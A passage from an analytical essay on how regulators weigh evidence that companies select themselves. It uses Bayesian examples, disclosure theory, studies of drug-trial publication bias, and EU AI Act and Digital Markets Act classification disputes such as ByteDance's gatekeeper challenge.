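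The Council admits that its new steps could delay action against a threat that designation would address more effectively. In *FSOC's Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations Undermines its Ability* (2026), Americans for Financial Reform objects that the proposal would erode the Council's authority over large insurers, mortgage lenders and private credit firms. Companies also hold much of the evidence on their own likelihood of failure and compliance costs. The Council can request data, but a company gains more from being hard to understand when the Council has more to prove.

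The Council describes its guidance as non-binding, but the MetLife case shows that a company can hold the Council to that guidance unless the Council openly explains a change. Each test the Council adds therefore gives companies another possible ground for a lawsuit.

The guidance may matter less than the Council's willingness to use it. The Council has not designated a company in more than a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, and that period includes more than two years under the 2023 guidance, which made designation easier. The Council was still working to finalize the proposal in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). It voted on its budget and minutes at its September 29 meeting, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council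 Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), so the 2023 guidance remained in force.

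## What can be inferred from evidence the company selected

A company that asks for a lower risk class decides whether to file, which argument to make and which results to include. A regulator can learn something from each choice, even when the data are incomplete. But the regulator can make serious mistakes if it treats the selected results as complete.

### What a petition reveals before anyone reads the data

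Filing costs money, so a company that expects to lose has less reason to file. Suppose half the products in a strict class are really low-risk, and that 80 percent of companies with low-risk products would file, compared with 40 percent of the others. Two thirds of the petitions would then concern low-risk products. Knowing that a company filed would therefore raise the estimated probability that its product is low-risk from 50 to 67 percent, even without any test results.

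Companies also file for reasons unrelated to risk. AIG asked to be released from its designation only after a change of administration, and device firms seem to petition when they have a product ready to sell.

A company's choice of argument is a weaker clue. A company with a strong safety study would normally submit it, so a challenge based only on the regulator's mistakes may mean that no such study exists. It may also mean that the company's lawyers found an easier way to win.

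Omissions can be more revealing than the evidence a company submits. Life Measurement's petition for its body-composition analyzers included no information on adverse events, although American device makers must keep complaint files. A file showing no adverse events would have helped the company, so a reviewer could reasonably count the omission against the petition. But the company may just have prepared the petition badly.

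### When silence is bad news

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed when a decision-maker should assume the worst about missing information. In his "persuasion game", an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, can withhold data but can't falsify it. If disclosure costs nothing and the decision-maker can detect any withholding, the interested party discloses everything relevant.

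Suppose every firm has a safety score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. If the regulator assumes that silent firms average 3, firms with a 4 or 5 will disclose their scores. The remaining firms average 2, so firms with a 3 now gain by disclosing too. That lowers the average to 1.5, and firms with a 2 disclose as well. Only firms with a 1 have nothing to gain, so the regulator can treat silence as a 1.

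This reasoning fails if the regulator doesn't know whether a firm has a score. Milgrom left that case open, and Dye (1985) analyzed it for company managers and investors in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Suppose half the firms never ran the test, and their products average 3. If firms that scored 1 or 2 also stay silent, the average for all silent firms is about 2.6. A firm with a 1 or 2 therefore does better by saying nothing, while a firm with a 3 still discloses.

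Silence can also have an innocent commercial reason. The contact lens makers kept favorable trials confidential because publishing them would have helped competitors.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The seller then reports the most favorable results, and the buyer should assume that every other result is no better than the worst one reported. Three excellent studies in a petition could therefore be much weaker evidence if the company ran thirty studies than if it ran only those three.

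In practice, people may not be skeptical enough of selected evidence. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants with private information disclosed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the participants on the receiving end weren't suspicious enough when nothing was disclosed, unless they got repeated feedback. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which participants acting as researchers could manipulate their samples to win approval. These participants behaved as theory predicts, but the evaluators often didn't. A regulator may go years without learning whether a decision was wrong, so it can't count on feedback to make it skeptical.

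### One pass from one test, or from five

Suppose a product has a 50 percent chance of being safe enough for the lower class. A safe product passes a certain test 90 percent of the time and a dangerous one 20 percent of the time. With even starting odds, Bayes' rule gives:

*probability that the product is safe = chance a safe product gives this evidence ÷ (that chance + chance a dangerous product gives it)*

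If the company announces a single test in advance and the product passes, the probability rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or 82 percent.

Now suppose the company may run five tests and submit one pass. A safe product will almost certainly pass at least once. A dangerous product fails all five only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵), so the company can submit a pass for it 67 percent of the time. The same certificate then raises the probability that the product is safe to only 1 ÷ (1 + 0.67), or 60 percent.

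The company hasn't lied, and the test is as accurate as before. The regulator has lost the information in the other four results:

| Passes in five tests | Chance if safe | Chance if dangerous | Probability of being safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.03% | 99.95% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 7% | 5% | 59% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 20% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 41% | 0.1% |

A company could submit the same single pass in any of these five situations. The 60 percent figure is an average across products that are almost certainly safe and products that are almost certainly dangerous.

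Instead of running five separate tests, a company can analyze one set of data in five ways and report the best result, much as banks could choose among defensible methods when estimating their own risk. The five results are usually similar, so the company gains less than it would from five separate tests.

### How sure the regulator has to be

The standard of proof should depend on the cost of each kind of error. If wrongly approving a dangerous product costs 50 times as much as wrongly refusing a safe one, the regulator should approve when:

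*probability safe × 1 > probability dangerous × 50*

That requires a probability above 50 ÷ 51, or about 98 percent. In the table below, each declared pass comes from one announced test, and each selected pass is the best result from a separate batch of up to five tests.

| Passes submitted | If declared in advance | If selected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 60% |
| 2 | 95% | 69% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 77% |
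| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 9 | Over 99.9% | 97% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 98.1% |

A regulator that knows the company is selecting its evidence can compensate by requiring ten passes instead of the three that are enough when tests are declared. A dangerous product has only a 0.8 percent chance of passing three declared tests (0.2³), but a 30 percent chance of producing three selected passes (0.67³). A regulator that mistook selected passes for declared ones would therefore approve almost forty times as many dangerous products.

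These figures assume that the regulator knows the pass rates and the maximum number of tries, and that half of products are safe. If only one in five were safe, the company would need four declared passes or 14 selected ones.

The weakest assumption is that the tests fail independently. Suppose a tenth of dangerous products have a fault that the test can't detect, so they always pass. The others pass 11 percent of the time, which keeps the average at 20 percent. Three declared passes then raise the probability that the product is safe only to 88 percent. No number of passes can raise it above 91 percent, because products with the hidden fault would still pass. Repeating this test could raise it to 98 percent only if fewer than one dangerous product in fifty had the hidden fault. The overall pass rate wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is the same whether or not the tests fail independently.

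### Who should decide when testing stops

So far, the amount of testing has been fixed, but in practice a company keeps testing until it has enough evidence or gives up. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model this as a contest between a company that pays for research and an evaluator that decides on approval. The company gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. Everyone sees the results as they arrive, and the company abandons the product if the news gets bad enough. The model compares three arrangements:

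| Who has control | Approval standard | Bad products approved | Good products abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company makes one take-it-or-leave-it request | Lowest | Most | Fewest |
| The evaluator sets a standard before research starts | In between | In between | In between |
| The evaluator can keep asking for more | Highest | Fewest | Most |

In the first arrangement the evaluator can still refuse, but the company stops testing as soon as the evaluator would rather approve than reject. With the figures above, that happens when the product is 98 percent likely to be safe. Of every 51 products approved at that threshold, 50 are safe and bring a benefit of 1 each, and one is dangerous and does harm of 50. On average, the evaluator therefore does no better than if it rejected everything. The 98 percent standard is right for a regulator that must decide immediately, but one that can get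 more research at the company's expense should usually ask for it.

An evaluator shouldn't keep raising its demands, because a company that expects endless requests gives up sooner, even on good products. Henry and Ottaviani show that both sides do better when the evaluator commits in advance to a somewhat lower standard. The FDA's holds on 510(k) submissions resemble an arrangement where the evaluator can always ask for more. A predetermined change control plan is closer to a commitment because it fixes the test and pass mark beforehand.

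If research were free and delay harmless, commitment would be ideal, and company control would let through too many bad products. But when research is expensive enough, company control gives the best overall result, because an evaluator that doesn't pay for the research or share the company's profit demands more evidence than is worth collecting.

That conclusion depends on counting the company's profit as a social benefit, so it applies less to a regulator whose job is to protect the public. The model also treats approval as irreversible. Its results would hold for private research only if the company could verifiably disclose its findings and the evaluator could see how long the research had lasted. A company that can hide how many tests it ran, as in the five-test example, doesn't meet those conditions.

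A regulator may also want to discourage research. In an extension of the model, a regulator that takes research costs into account sometimes sets a standard high enough to stop companies from testing unpromising products. The FDA can do something similar by blocking human trials before they begin. Of the 1,410 applications it received in 2013, it put 8.9 percent on hold and later allowed about half of those to proceed.

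### Which products reach the regulator

A regulator's error rate also depends on which products companies submit. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, model a firm that knows more than the regulator about its product. The firm can submit the product, run up to two public experiments first, or withdraw. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm, so some firms submit products that the regulator would reject if it had their information.

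In this model, expensive applications can increase the share of submissions that are wrongly approved. A firm that pays a lot to apply appears confident, so the regulator approves more often, and some of the extra approvals are mistakes. Making petitions cheaper should have the opposite effect, provided the regulator becomes more skeptical in response.

Large, experienced firms can usually test more cheaply, which affects how a regulator interprets the timing of their submissions. Such a firm could easily keep testing a weak product in the hope of a better record, so the regulator takes an early submission as a sign of quality. The regulator then becomes more willing to approve the product and makes more mistakes. After long testing, the regulator instead wonders why a firm that can test so cheaply didn't submit earlier, and examines the product more skeptically.

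Carpenter and Ting tested these predictions on two sets of drugs the FDA had approved. For 196 drugs from 1976 to 1985, they counted lines of serious labeling changes after approval. For 1,071 later drugs, they checked whether each had been withdrawn in at least one other highly developed country (6.1 percent had) or had failed to enter at least five such markets.

The results after long testing support the model. Among large firms, a one-standard-deviation increase in experience was associated with a 9-percentage-point fall in foreign withdrawals. The evidence on early submissions is much weaker. Labeling changes increased with experience, as predicted, but the increase was statistically significant only in a group of 18 drugs.

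They also examined a 1992 law that charged companies user fees to pay for faster reviews. They treat the law as making submission cheaper, because faster review was worth far more to companies than the fees. Shorter approval times were associated with fewer apparent mistakes, but the link was significant only when failure to enter foreign markets was the measure of a mistake. That measure may reflect companies' marketing decisions, and methods for detecting dangerous drugs may also have improved over the same period.

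### What sponsored research shows

Drug trials offer a rare chance to see how much selection changes the evidence. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the versions published in journals. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, three were published as negative or doubtful, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 22 were not published.

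In the journals, 94 percent of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA's figure for all the trials was 51 percent. The published effect sizes were on average 32 percent larger than those in the FDA data. The drugs still beat placebo in the combined FDA data, so selection had exaggerated a real benefit.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues (2017), covers 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report favorable results on effectiveness (95 percent confidence interval 17 to 37 percent) and 34 percent more likely to reach favorable conclusions (19 to 51 percent). They were also 37 percent more likely to report favorable results on harms, but the interval ran from 36 percent less likely to 193 percent more likely. The review is therefore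 much better evidence of bias in findings on effectiveness than in findings on safety.

The usual reply is that companies choose better products to test. A firm that has seen promising early results is more likely to pay for a large trial, so its trials should succeed more often even if it runs them perfectly. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies did about as well as others on standard checks such as randomization, and somewhat better on blinding, so sloppy research is an unlikely explanation. But those checks don't test whether the company asked an easy question.

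The two explanations have opposite implications. In the example, half of all products are safe and 55 percent pass a declared test. Suppose the pass rate for sponsored tests is 27 percent higher, or about 70 percent. If the whole increase comes from dangerous products passing, a product that passes a sponsored test has a 64 percent chance of being safe. If it comes instead from companies testing a larger share of safe products, the chance is 92 percent, compared with 82 percent for an ordinary declared pass. A regulator can't tell from the difference in pass rates which explanation is right.

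Trials that compare competing drugs help show whether a company's favorable results come from a better product or from the way the trial was designed. Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed such trials of newer antipsychotics in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. In 90 percent of the company-sponsored trials, the overall result favored the sponsor's drug. Better products can't explain this, because the three drugs in the title can't each be better than the next. The choice of doses, patients and outcome measures can explain it. A company may pick a comparison that suits its drug without hiding any results, so a regulator that receives every result still has to check whether the comparison was fair.

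### What each remedy would add

The example gives a rough way to compare remedies, using the 60 percent from one selected pass as the starting point:

| Evidence the regulator receives | Probability of being safe |
|---|---|
| One selected pass from up to five tries | 60% |
| One pass, with penalties that stop four companies in five from selecting | 76% |
| One pass on a test registered in advance | 82% |
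| One selected pass and one pass from an independent laboratory | 87% |
| All five results, with four passes | 98.1% |

A company that registers each test before running it can't later choose which attempts to count. If it registers five tests and reports one pass, the regulator knows that four outcomes are missing, which is the condition that Milgrom's result needs. The regulator can then treat the missing outcomes as failures, which lowers the probability to 0.1 percent and gives any company with better results a strong reason to disclose them.

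Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found that, among large heart and lung trials funded by the US government, 17 of 30 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome before 2000, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Other things changed too, including the quality of the standard treatments that new ones were compared with. Registration also does little if nobody checks trials against their registered plans. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did so for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58.

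Full disclosure of test results adds the most here, and it also protects safe products. A safe product has a 73 percent chance of passing three declared tests in a row, but a 92 percent chance of passing at least four out of five. A dangerous product has less than a 1 percent chance under either rule. But a company that must reveal every result may avoid tests it could fail, so disclosure works better if the regulator also requires a minimum amount of testing.

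Replication by a laboratory that the company doesn't control adds as much evidence as any declared test. The company's selected pass adds very little, so the regulator would still need three independent passes to reach 98 percent, the same number as if the company had submitted nothing. Replication is more valuable against a shared flaw, provided the laboratory uses a different method. In the case where a tenth of dangerous products had a hidden fault, three passes left the probability at 88 percent. One pass on a different test with unrelated errors would raise it to 97 percent. The company also must not be able to hire five laboratories and submit only the best report.

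Penalties for omission make the other rules believable, but they have to be very effective when the standard of proof is high. If one company in five still selects its results, three supposedly declared passes give only 92 percent confidence. To reach 98 percent, no more than about 2 percent of companies can be selecting their results. If a lower risk class is worth $50 million to a company and one omission in ten is discovered, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to make hiding results unprofitable.

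A regulator can't safely treat each missing result as a sign of bad news, because many results are late or absent for ordinary reasons. DeVito and colleagues (2020) examined 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors were required by US law to post results within a year of completion. Only 41 percent met the deadline, and the FDA had not yet fined anyone. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-government sponsors, so commercial motives can't explain most of the missing results.

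## How an AI developer can contest classification under EU law

An AI developer can argue that its general-purpose model doesn't belong in the EU AI Act's systemic-risk class. Like the petitioners described above, the developer chooses its own evidence. But it has to present that evidence very early, sometimes before it has trained the model, and follow the stricter rules while it waits for an answer.

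### The compute presumption

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model enters the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication).

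A common approximation for language models is:

*training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 170 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold.

Developers of models in the class must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but the exemption does not cover models in the class.

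The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will apply these rules. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission treats a model as the same model whatever its developer does to it after the main training run starts. Later training therefore adds to the model's total training compute, and a model that starts below the threshold can cross it after release.

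### From notification to decision

Article 52 sets out the procedure, and the European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the text as amended up to July 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total they will use before the main training run. The deadline can therefore pass before training starts. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes how the developer reached it.

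A developer submits any arguments against the classification "with its notification". If the Commission intends to reject them, it sends the developer a draft decision, lets the developer see the file and hears its response. The final decision must give reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision, and the developer's duties continue in the meantime. A slow decision harms the developer less than it would the manufacturer of a new class III medical device, because the developer can sell the model while it waits.

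If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the model leaves the class on the day the Commission tells the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the decision relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. This reduces the benefit of leaving out unfavorable test results, but only if the omission is discovered.

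If the Commission rejects the arguments, the developer can ask the General Court to annul the decision. A developer that never notifies can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can put the model in the class anyway.

Different rules apply when the Commission designates a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can consider factors such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and then needs "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. A developer that thinks the designation was wrong from the start has to sue, because a better analysis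 of the old facts is apparently not enough for a reassessment. American regulators accepted such an analysis when they released Prudential from its designation.

Article 52 provides for reassessment only of models the Commission has designated. A model classified through the compute presumption has no equivalent way out, even if much better models appear a year later. The Commission can raise the compute threshold for everyone, but only through new legislation called a delegated act.

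The Commission must publish and update a list of the models in the class, but Article 52 does not require it to publish developers' arguments or its replies. The list can't show whether anyone has contested a classification, because a model would appear on it like any other if the challenge failed and would not appear if it succeeded. The guidelines contain no decided cases, because the Commission published them two weeks before the rules began to apply.

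### What the developer has to show

The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The developer has to produce the evidence, and the Commission asks for whatever is known about the model's capabilities at the time of notification. This includes benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. A forecast can come from a scaling analysis, in which the developer trains smaller models and extrapolates from their results.

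The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters and training techniques, the amount of training data and how they selected it, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. It also advises them to state which tools the model is expected to use and how much text it can take in at once. These matter because a model that does poorly on a test without tools may do much better when it can search the web or run code.

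The developer has to compare its model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and the Commission does not treat "high-impact" as a fixed level. This helps developers that are well behind the leaders, but it is also a weakness in the test, because a model's danger doesn't depend on how good its competitors are. A model that is unremarkable in 2027 could help someone with a cyberattack more than any model available in 2024, and its developer could still have a good argument for removing it from the class.

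A developer can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept safeguards, whether in place or planned, as grounds for this argument. In its view, the model still poses the risk, and the safeguards are part of how the developer must manage it.

The Commission's position on safeguards resembles EU chemical law, where a sealed drum doesn't change the classification of the acid inside. It differs from American device law, where special controls can justify a lower class. The position seems right for AI, because users may get around a safeguard and a developer can quickly switch it off. GE Capital, by contrast, got its classification lifted by selling the businesses that created the risk. The closest equivalent for an AI developer is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never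 learns it. Under the guidelines, data selection is relevant to capabilities, but the passage on safeguards doesn't cover this case. Even if the Commission accepted the argument, a model without knowledge of dangerous biology might still match the leading models at programming.

A developer that stays in the class can still do less testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, as described above.

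### A model at twice the threshold

Suppose a developer is about to train the 170-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. It has trained two small versions and tested them on a broad set of difficult questions. The larger one used ten times as much compute and got 45 percent of the questions wrong instead of 60 percent, so its error rate was 0.75 times as high. The developer assumes that every further tenfold increase will have the same effect. The planned model uses 20 times as much compute as the larger trial, which is about 1.3 tenfold steps:

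*forecast error rate = 45% × 0.75¹·³ = 31%*

| | Training compute | Questions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 10²³ | 60% |
| Second trial | 10²⁴ | 45% |
| Forecast for a model at the threshold | 10²⁵ | 34% |
| Forecast for the planned model | 2 × 10²⁵ | 31% |
| Leading models (invented for this example) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8% |

On these figures the developer has a reasonable case, because its model would make almost four times as many errors as the leading models. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, but that makes little difference here because doubling the compute only lowers the forecast from 34 to 31 percent.

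The forecast has two weaknesses. First, it relies on only two small trials to predict the performance of a model that uses 20 times as much compute as the larger trial. Second, the developer could adopt better methods later. Such methods must partly explain the leaders' 8 percent error rate, since the developer's own trend predicts 21 percent at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If extra training and access to tools halved the model's errors to about 15 percent, it would be much closer to the leaders, and the developer would have to notify the Commission again.

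The developer should therefore submit forecasts for several kinds of task, with and without tools, and explain what further training it plans. If it reported only the 31 percent, the Commission could reasonably ask what had been left out. Here is how some other arguments for the same model would probably fare:

| Argument | Probable answer |
|---|---|
| The estimate is wrong, and training will take only 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations | The presumption doesn't apply if the new figure is sound, but later training still counts |
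| The model can only transcribe speech | It isn't a general-purpose model, so the class doesn't apply |
| Filters block dangerous requests | Not a ground for leaving the class |
| Few Europeans will use the model | Not enough alone, because systemic risk also covers foreseeable harm to health or security |
| The model matches the leaders in programming but not in other subjects | Uncertain, because the guidelines don't explain how to combine uneven results |

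### Where the wording comes from

Under its guidelines, the Commission asks whether a developer's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The phrase comes from the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law on large online platforms. That law imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services many businesses need to reach their customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it exceeds certain financial and user thresholds, but the company can argue otherwise.

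| | Digital Markets Act, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company presents | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments", with its notification | The same |
| How often the law expects this to succeed | "Exceptionally" | "Exceptionally" |
| Basis for the exception | The circumstances in which the service operates | The model's specific characteristics |
| "Manifestly" | In the law | Only in the Commission's guidelines |
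| If the arguments are strong enough | The Commission can open a market investigation | The model leaves the class |

The Commission also took its sentence about the burden of production almost word for word from the introduction to the Digital Markets Act.

Developers could dispute the last two rows. The word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52, so a developer could claim that the Commission has raised the standard of proof without authority. But Article 52 requires the Commission to reject unsubstantiated arguments from a developer that could not "demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risks. Read literally, demonstrating this is harder than calling a presumption into question, so the Commission's standard may be the more lenient one.

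### TikTok's challenge

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was the first company to test this wording in court. In July 2023 it notified the Commission that it might be a gatekeeper but argued that it should not be treated as one. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, above the threshold of 45 million. ByteDance was worth more than €75 billion, the threshold for the law to presume a significant impact on the EU market. The Commission sent its preliminary views on July 26, received ByteDance's reply a week later and designated the company a gatekeeper on September 5, without a market investigation.

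ByteDance sued, arguing that its EU revenue was low and that most of its value came from China, so its worldwide value was a poor measure of its importance in Europe. It also pointed out that most TikTok users had accounts on other social networks (multi-homing), so businesses could reach the same people elsewhere. It described itself as a challenger whose short-video format larger rivals had copied.

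The General Court (2024) dismissed ByteDance's case in July 2024, though it did not accept all of the Commission's reasoning. The Commission had called ByteDance's low European revenue irrelevant, but the court held that such revenue could help rebut the presumption if other evidence showed that the company's worldwide value gave it little strength in Europe. ByteDance had no such evidence. It could spend money earned in China on expanding in Europe, and it had not shown that regulatory or cultural barriers would prevent this.

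According to *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary on the case, the court found multi-homing (using several services at once) unsurprising because Facebook and Instagram were already dominant when TikTok arrived in 2018. Many TikTok users already had accounts there and kept them. This is a fair reply, because using two services doesn't show that a person, or a business trying to reach that person, could easily give one up.

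The court also held that a company's evidence need not be numerical, as long as it relates directly to the presumption. For an AI developer, this suggests that a well-supported explanation of why a model can't do something could count alongside the model's benchmark scores.

ByteDance's complaint about procedure was stronger. The Commission never told ByteDance before the decision that it thought the company had an "ecosystem" of connected services, although ByteDance had argued that it lacked one. The General Court accepted that this had happened but found that the Commission's other reasons were enough to support the decision. It also held that a company can't bring new rebuttal evidence to court if it didn't first give it to the Commission. The Commission has promised AI developers a draft decision, which should make this kind of surprise less likely.

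### How much doubt a company must raise

The main dispute was over the standard of proof. ByteDance argued that "doubts", or evidence that looked sufficient at first sight, should be enough to make the Commission investigate. The General Court disagreed, holding that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" require a company to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question. The court also said that the Commission could not require a company to disprove the presumption conclusively.

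ByteDance appealed in September 2024 (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 26 September 2024 by Bytedance Ltd*, 2024), and 15 judges of the Court of Justice heard the case on May 12, 2026. The company told them that it only had to "call into question" its gatekeeper status, not disprove it (Crofts, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*, 2026). It argued that the first stage concerns only whether the presumption should apply, and that the investigation that follows should determine whether the company really is a gatekeeper. The Commission replied that the law contains a single standard and that the burden stays on the company throughout.

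ByteDance's lawyer also said that 70 to 80 percent of TikTok's users were on several other platforms, according to *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (Foo, 2026). The Commission's lawyer answered that particular groups of users might still depend on TikTok. Courthouse News reports that the Commission responded to ByteDance's claim to be a challenger by saying the law was meant to catch fast-growing platforms before it was too late to restrain them.

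Wolters Kluwer's commentator has some sympathy with ByteDance. A company with only one chance to submit evidence can't easily predict how much it will need, so it makes sense to require less at first and more during an investigation. But the commentator doubts that ByteDance's reading would lower the standard very much, since "manifestly" seems to require unmistakably clear evidence under either reading.

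On October 15, 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the Court to dismiss the appeal. The Court had asked for an opinion on only part of the case. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that Biondi would keep the "high degree of plausibility" standard and require arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". But once a company meets that standard, the Commission would have to investigate before rejecting its arguments. The Court had not ruled when Schrepel wrote on October 19, and it doesn't have to follow the opinion.

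Schrepel, a scholar of competition law, objects that this reverses the usual rules in that field, where the authority has to prove its case and companies can bring new evidence to court. He attributes the reversal to the law's design rather than to a mistake by Biondi. The EU adopted the thresholds for a reasonable purpose, to avoid years of argument about each company, but the design makes the outcome depend heavily on the evidence a company can gather before it notifies.

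An AI developer would find that even harder. TikTok had years of figures on its users, whereas the developer in the earlier example has two small trials and a forecast. If the Court applied Biondi's standard to the AI Act, the lack of any results with tools would be an easy weakness to identify. If the developer could only produce new evidence after the notification, it might come too late, although the right to respond to a draft decision should give the developer some chance to add to its case.

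Meeting the standard also has different consequences under the two laws. Under the Digital Markets Act, a company that meets it gets an investigation, which could still go against it. Article 52 of the AI Act has no investigation stage, so a developer that meets the same standard leaves the class. If the Court of Justice accepted ByteDance's lower standard, there would be good reason not to extend it to AI, because doubt alone about a model's capabilities would then be enough to release the model from the stricter rules.

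### Companies that avoided designation

Some companies have rebutted the gatekeeper presumption. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser outright. It investigated Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising services, and designated none of them. The commentator notes that every company that got such an investigation avoided designation for the service concerned, though the browser company Opera has prompted a court challenge to the Microsoft decision. This record explains why ByteDance fought so hard for an investigation, but the Commission presumably investigated only the stronger cases, so ByteDance might not have won even if it had got one.

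On June 3, 2026, the General Court annulled Meta's gatekeeper designation for Marketplace, a classified advertising service, but upheld it for Messenger, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1078/23* (2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta's designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA* explains that after Meta changed Marketplace in 2023, the Commission's method of identifying its business users was no longer adequate. The Commission had therefore not established that Marketplace was an important gateway.

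An AI developer could similarly dispute the estimate of its model's training compute. If the estimate is only slightly above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the developer should check the calculation first, because proving that the model is unexceptional is much harder.

### Where the developer decides for itself

The AI Act treats AI systems for particular uses much more leniently than general-purpose models. It lists some of these systems as "high-risk", such as those for screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and grading exams. But under Article 6(3), a company that supplies a system for a listed use can decide for itself that the system is not high-risk.

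To be exempt from high-risk classification, a system must pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in earlier human decisions without replacing human judgment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A program that puts job applications into a standard format could probably qualify. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so one that predicts each applicant's performance from personal data could not qualify.

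A company that contests its AI system's high-risk classification has to document its reasoning before it sells the system, show the documentation to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. It doesn't need anyone's approval. An authority that disagrees can require the company to comply with the high-risk rules, and can fine the company if it misclassified the system to avoid those rules.

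| | Model above the compute threshold | Model designated by the Commission | System for a listed high-risk use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission | The Commission | The company, subject to later checks |
| When the company makes its case | With its notification | At least six months after designation | Before sale |
| What it must show | The model is not among the most advanced, or presents no systemic risk for another reason | New reasons since the designation | No significant risk, and one of four conditions |
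| If the authority does nothing | The model stays in the class | The model stays in the class | The system stays out of the class |

The last row matters most in practice. A developer contesting the classification of an AI model needs the Commission to accept its argument, but a company that exempts its own system under Article 6(3) can rely on a weak argument until an authority notices. Registration is important because the authority needs to know that the system exists. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty for systems that companies exempt themselves, but the final amendments, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, kept both the registration and documentation duties.

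The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. According to the Council of the EU's notes on the proposal, Article 6 has no effect until its part of the Act applies, so no system legally counts as high-risk before then. Companies can prepare their assessments now, but authorities can't yet enforce the classification.

The four conditions leave a lot to interpretation. A program that summarizes job applications might be doing preparatory work, or it might effectively decide which applicants the employer takes seriously. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines by February 2, 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission was still preparing these guidelines when it proposed the amendments in November 2025.

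## How the burden of proof for AI safety claims could be structured

A developer that gets its model out of the EU's stricter class has mainly shown that the model is weaker than the leading ones. The companies that make the leading models can't argue this, so they have to argue that a very capable model is safe enough to release. American law does not yet settle how much evidence that takes or who loses if the evidence is unclear.

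### The evidence developers offer

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including harmful tasks such as breaking into a computer network. A low score supports the claim that the hazard is absent. If the score is high, the developer can instead support a claim about controls with safeguard tests, in which people try to get past the model's refusals, the filters on its answers and the systems that monitor its work.

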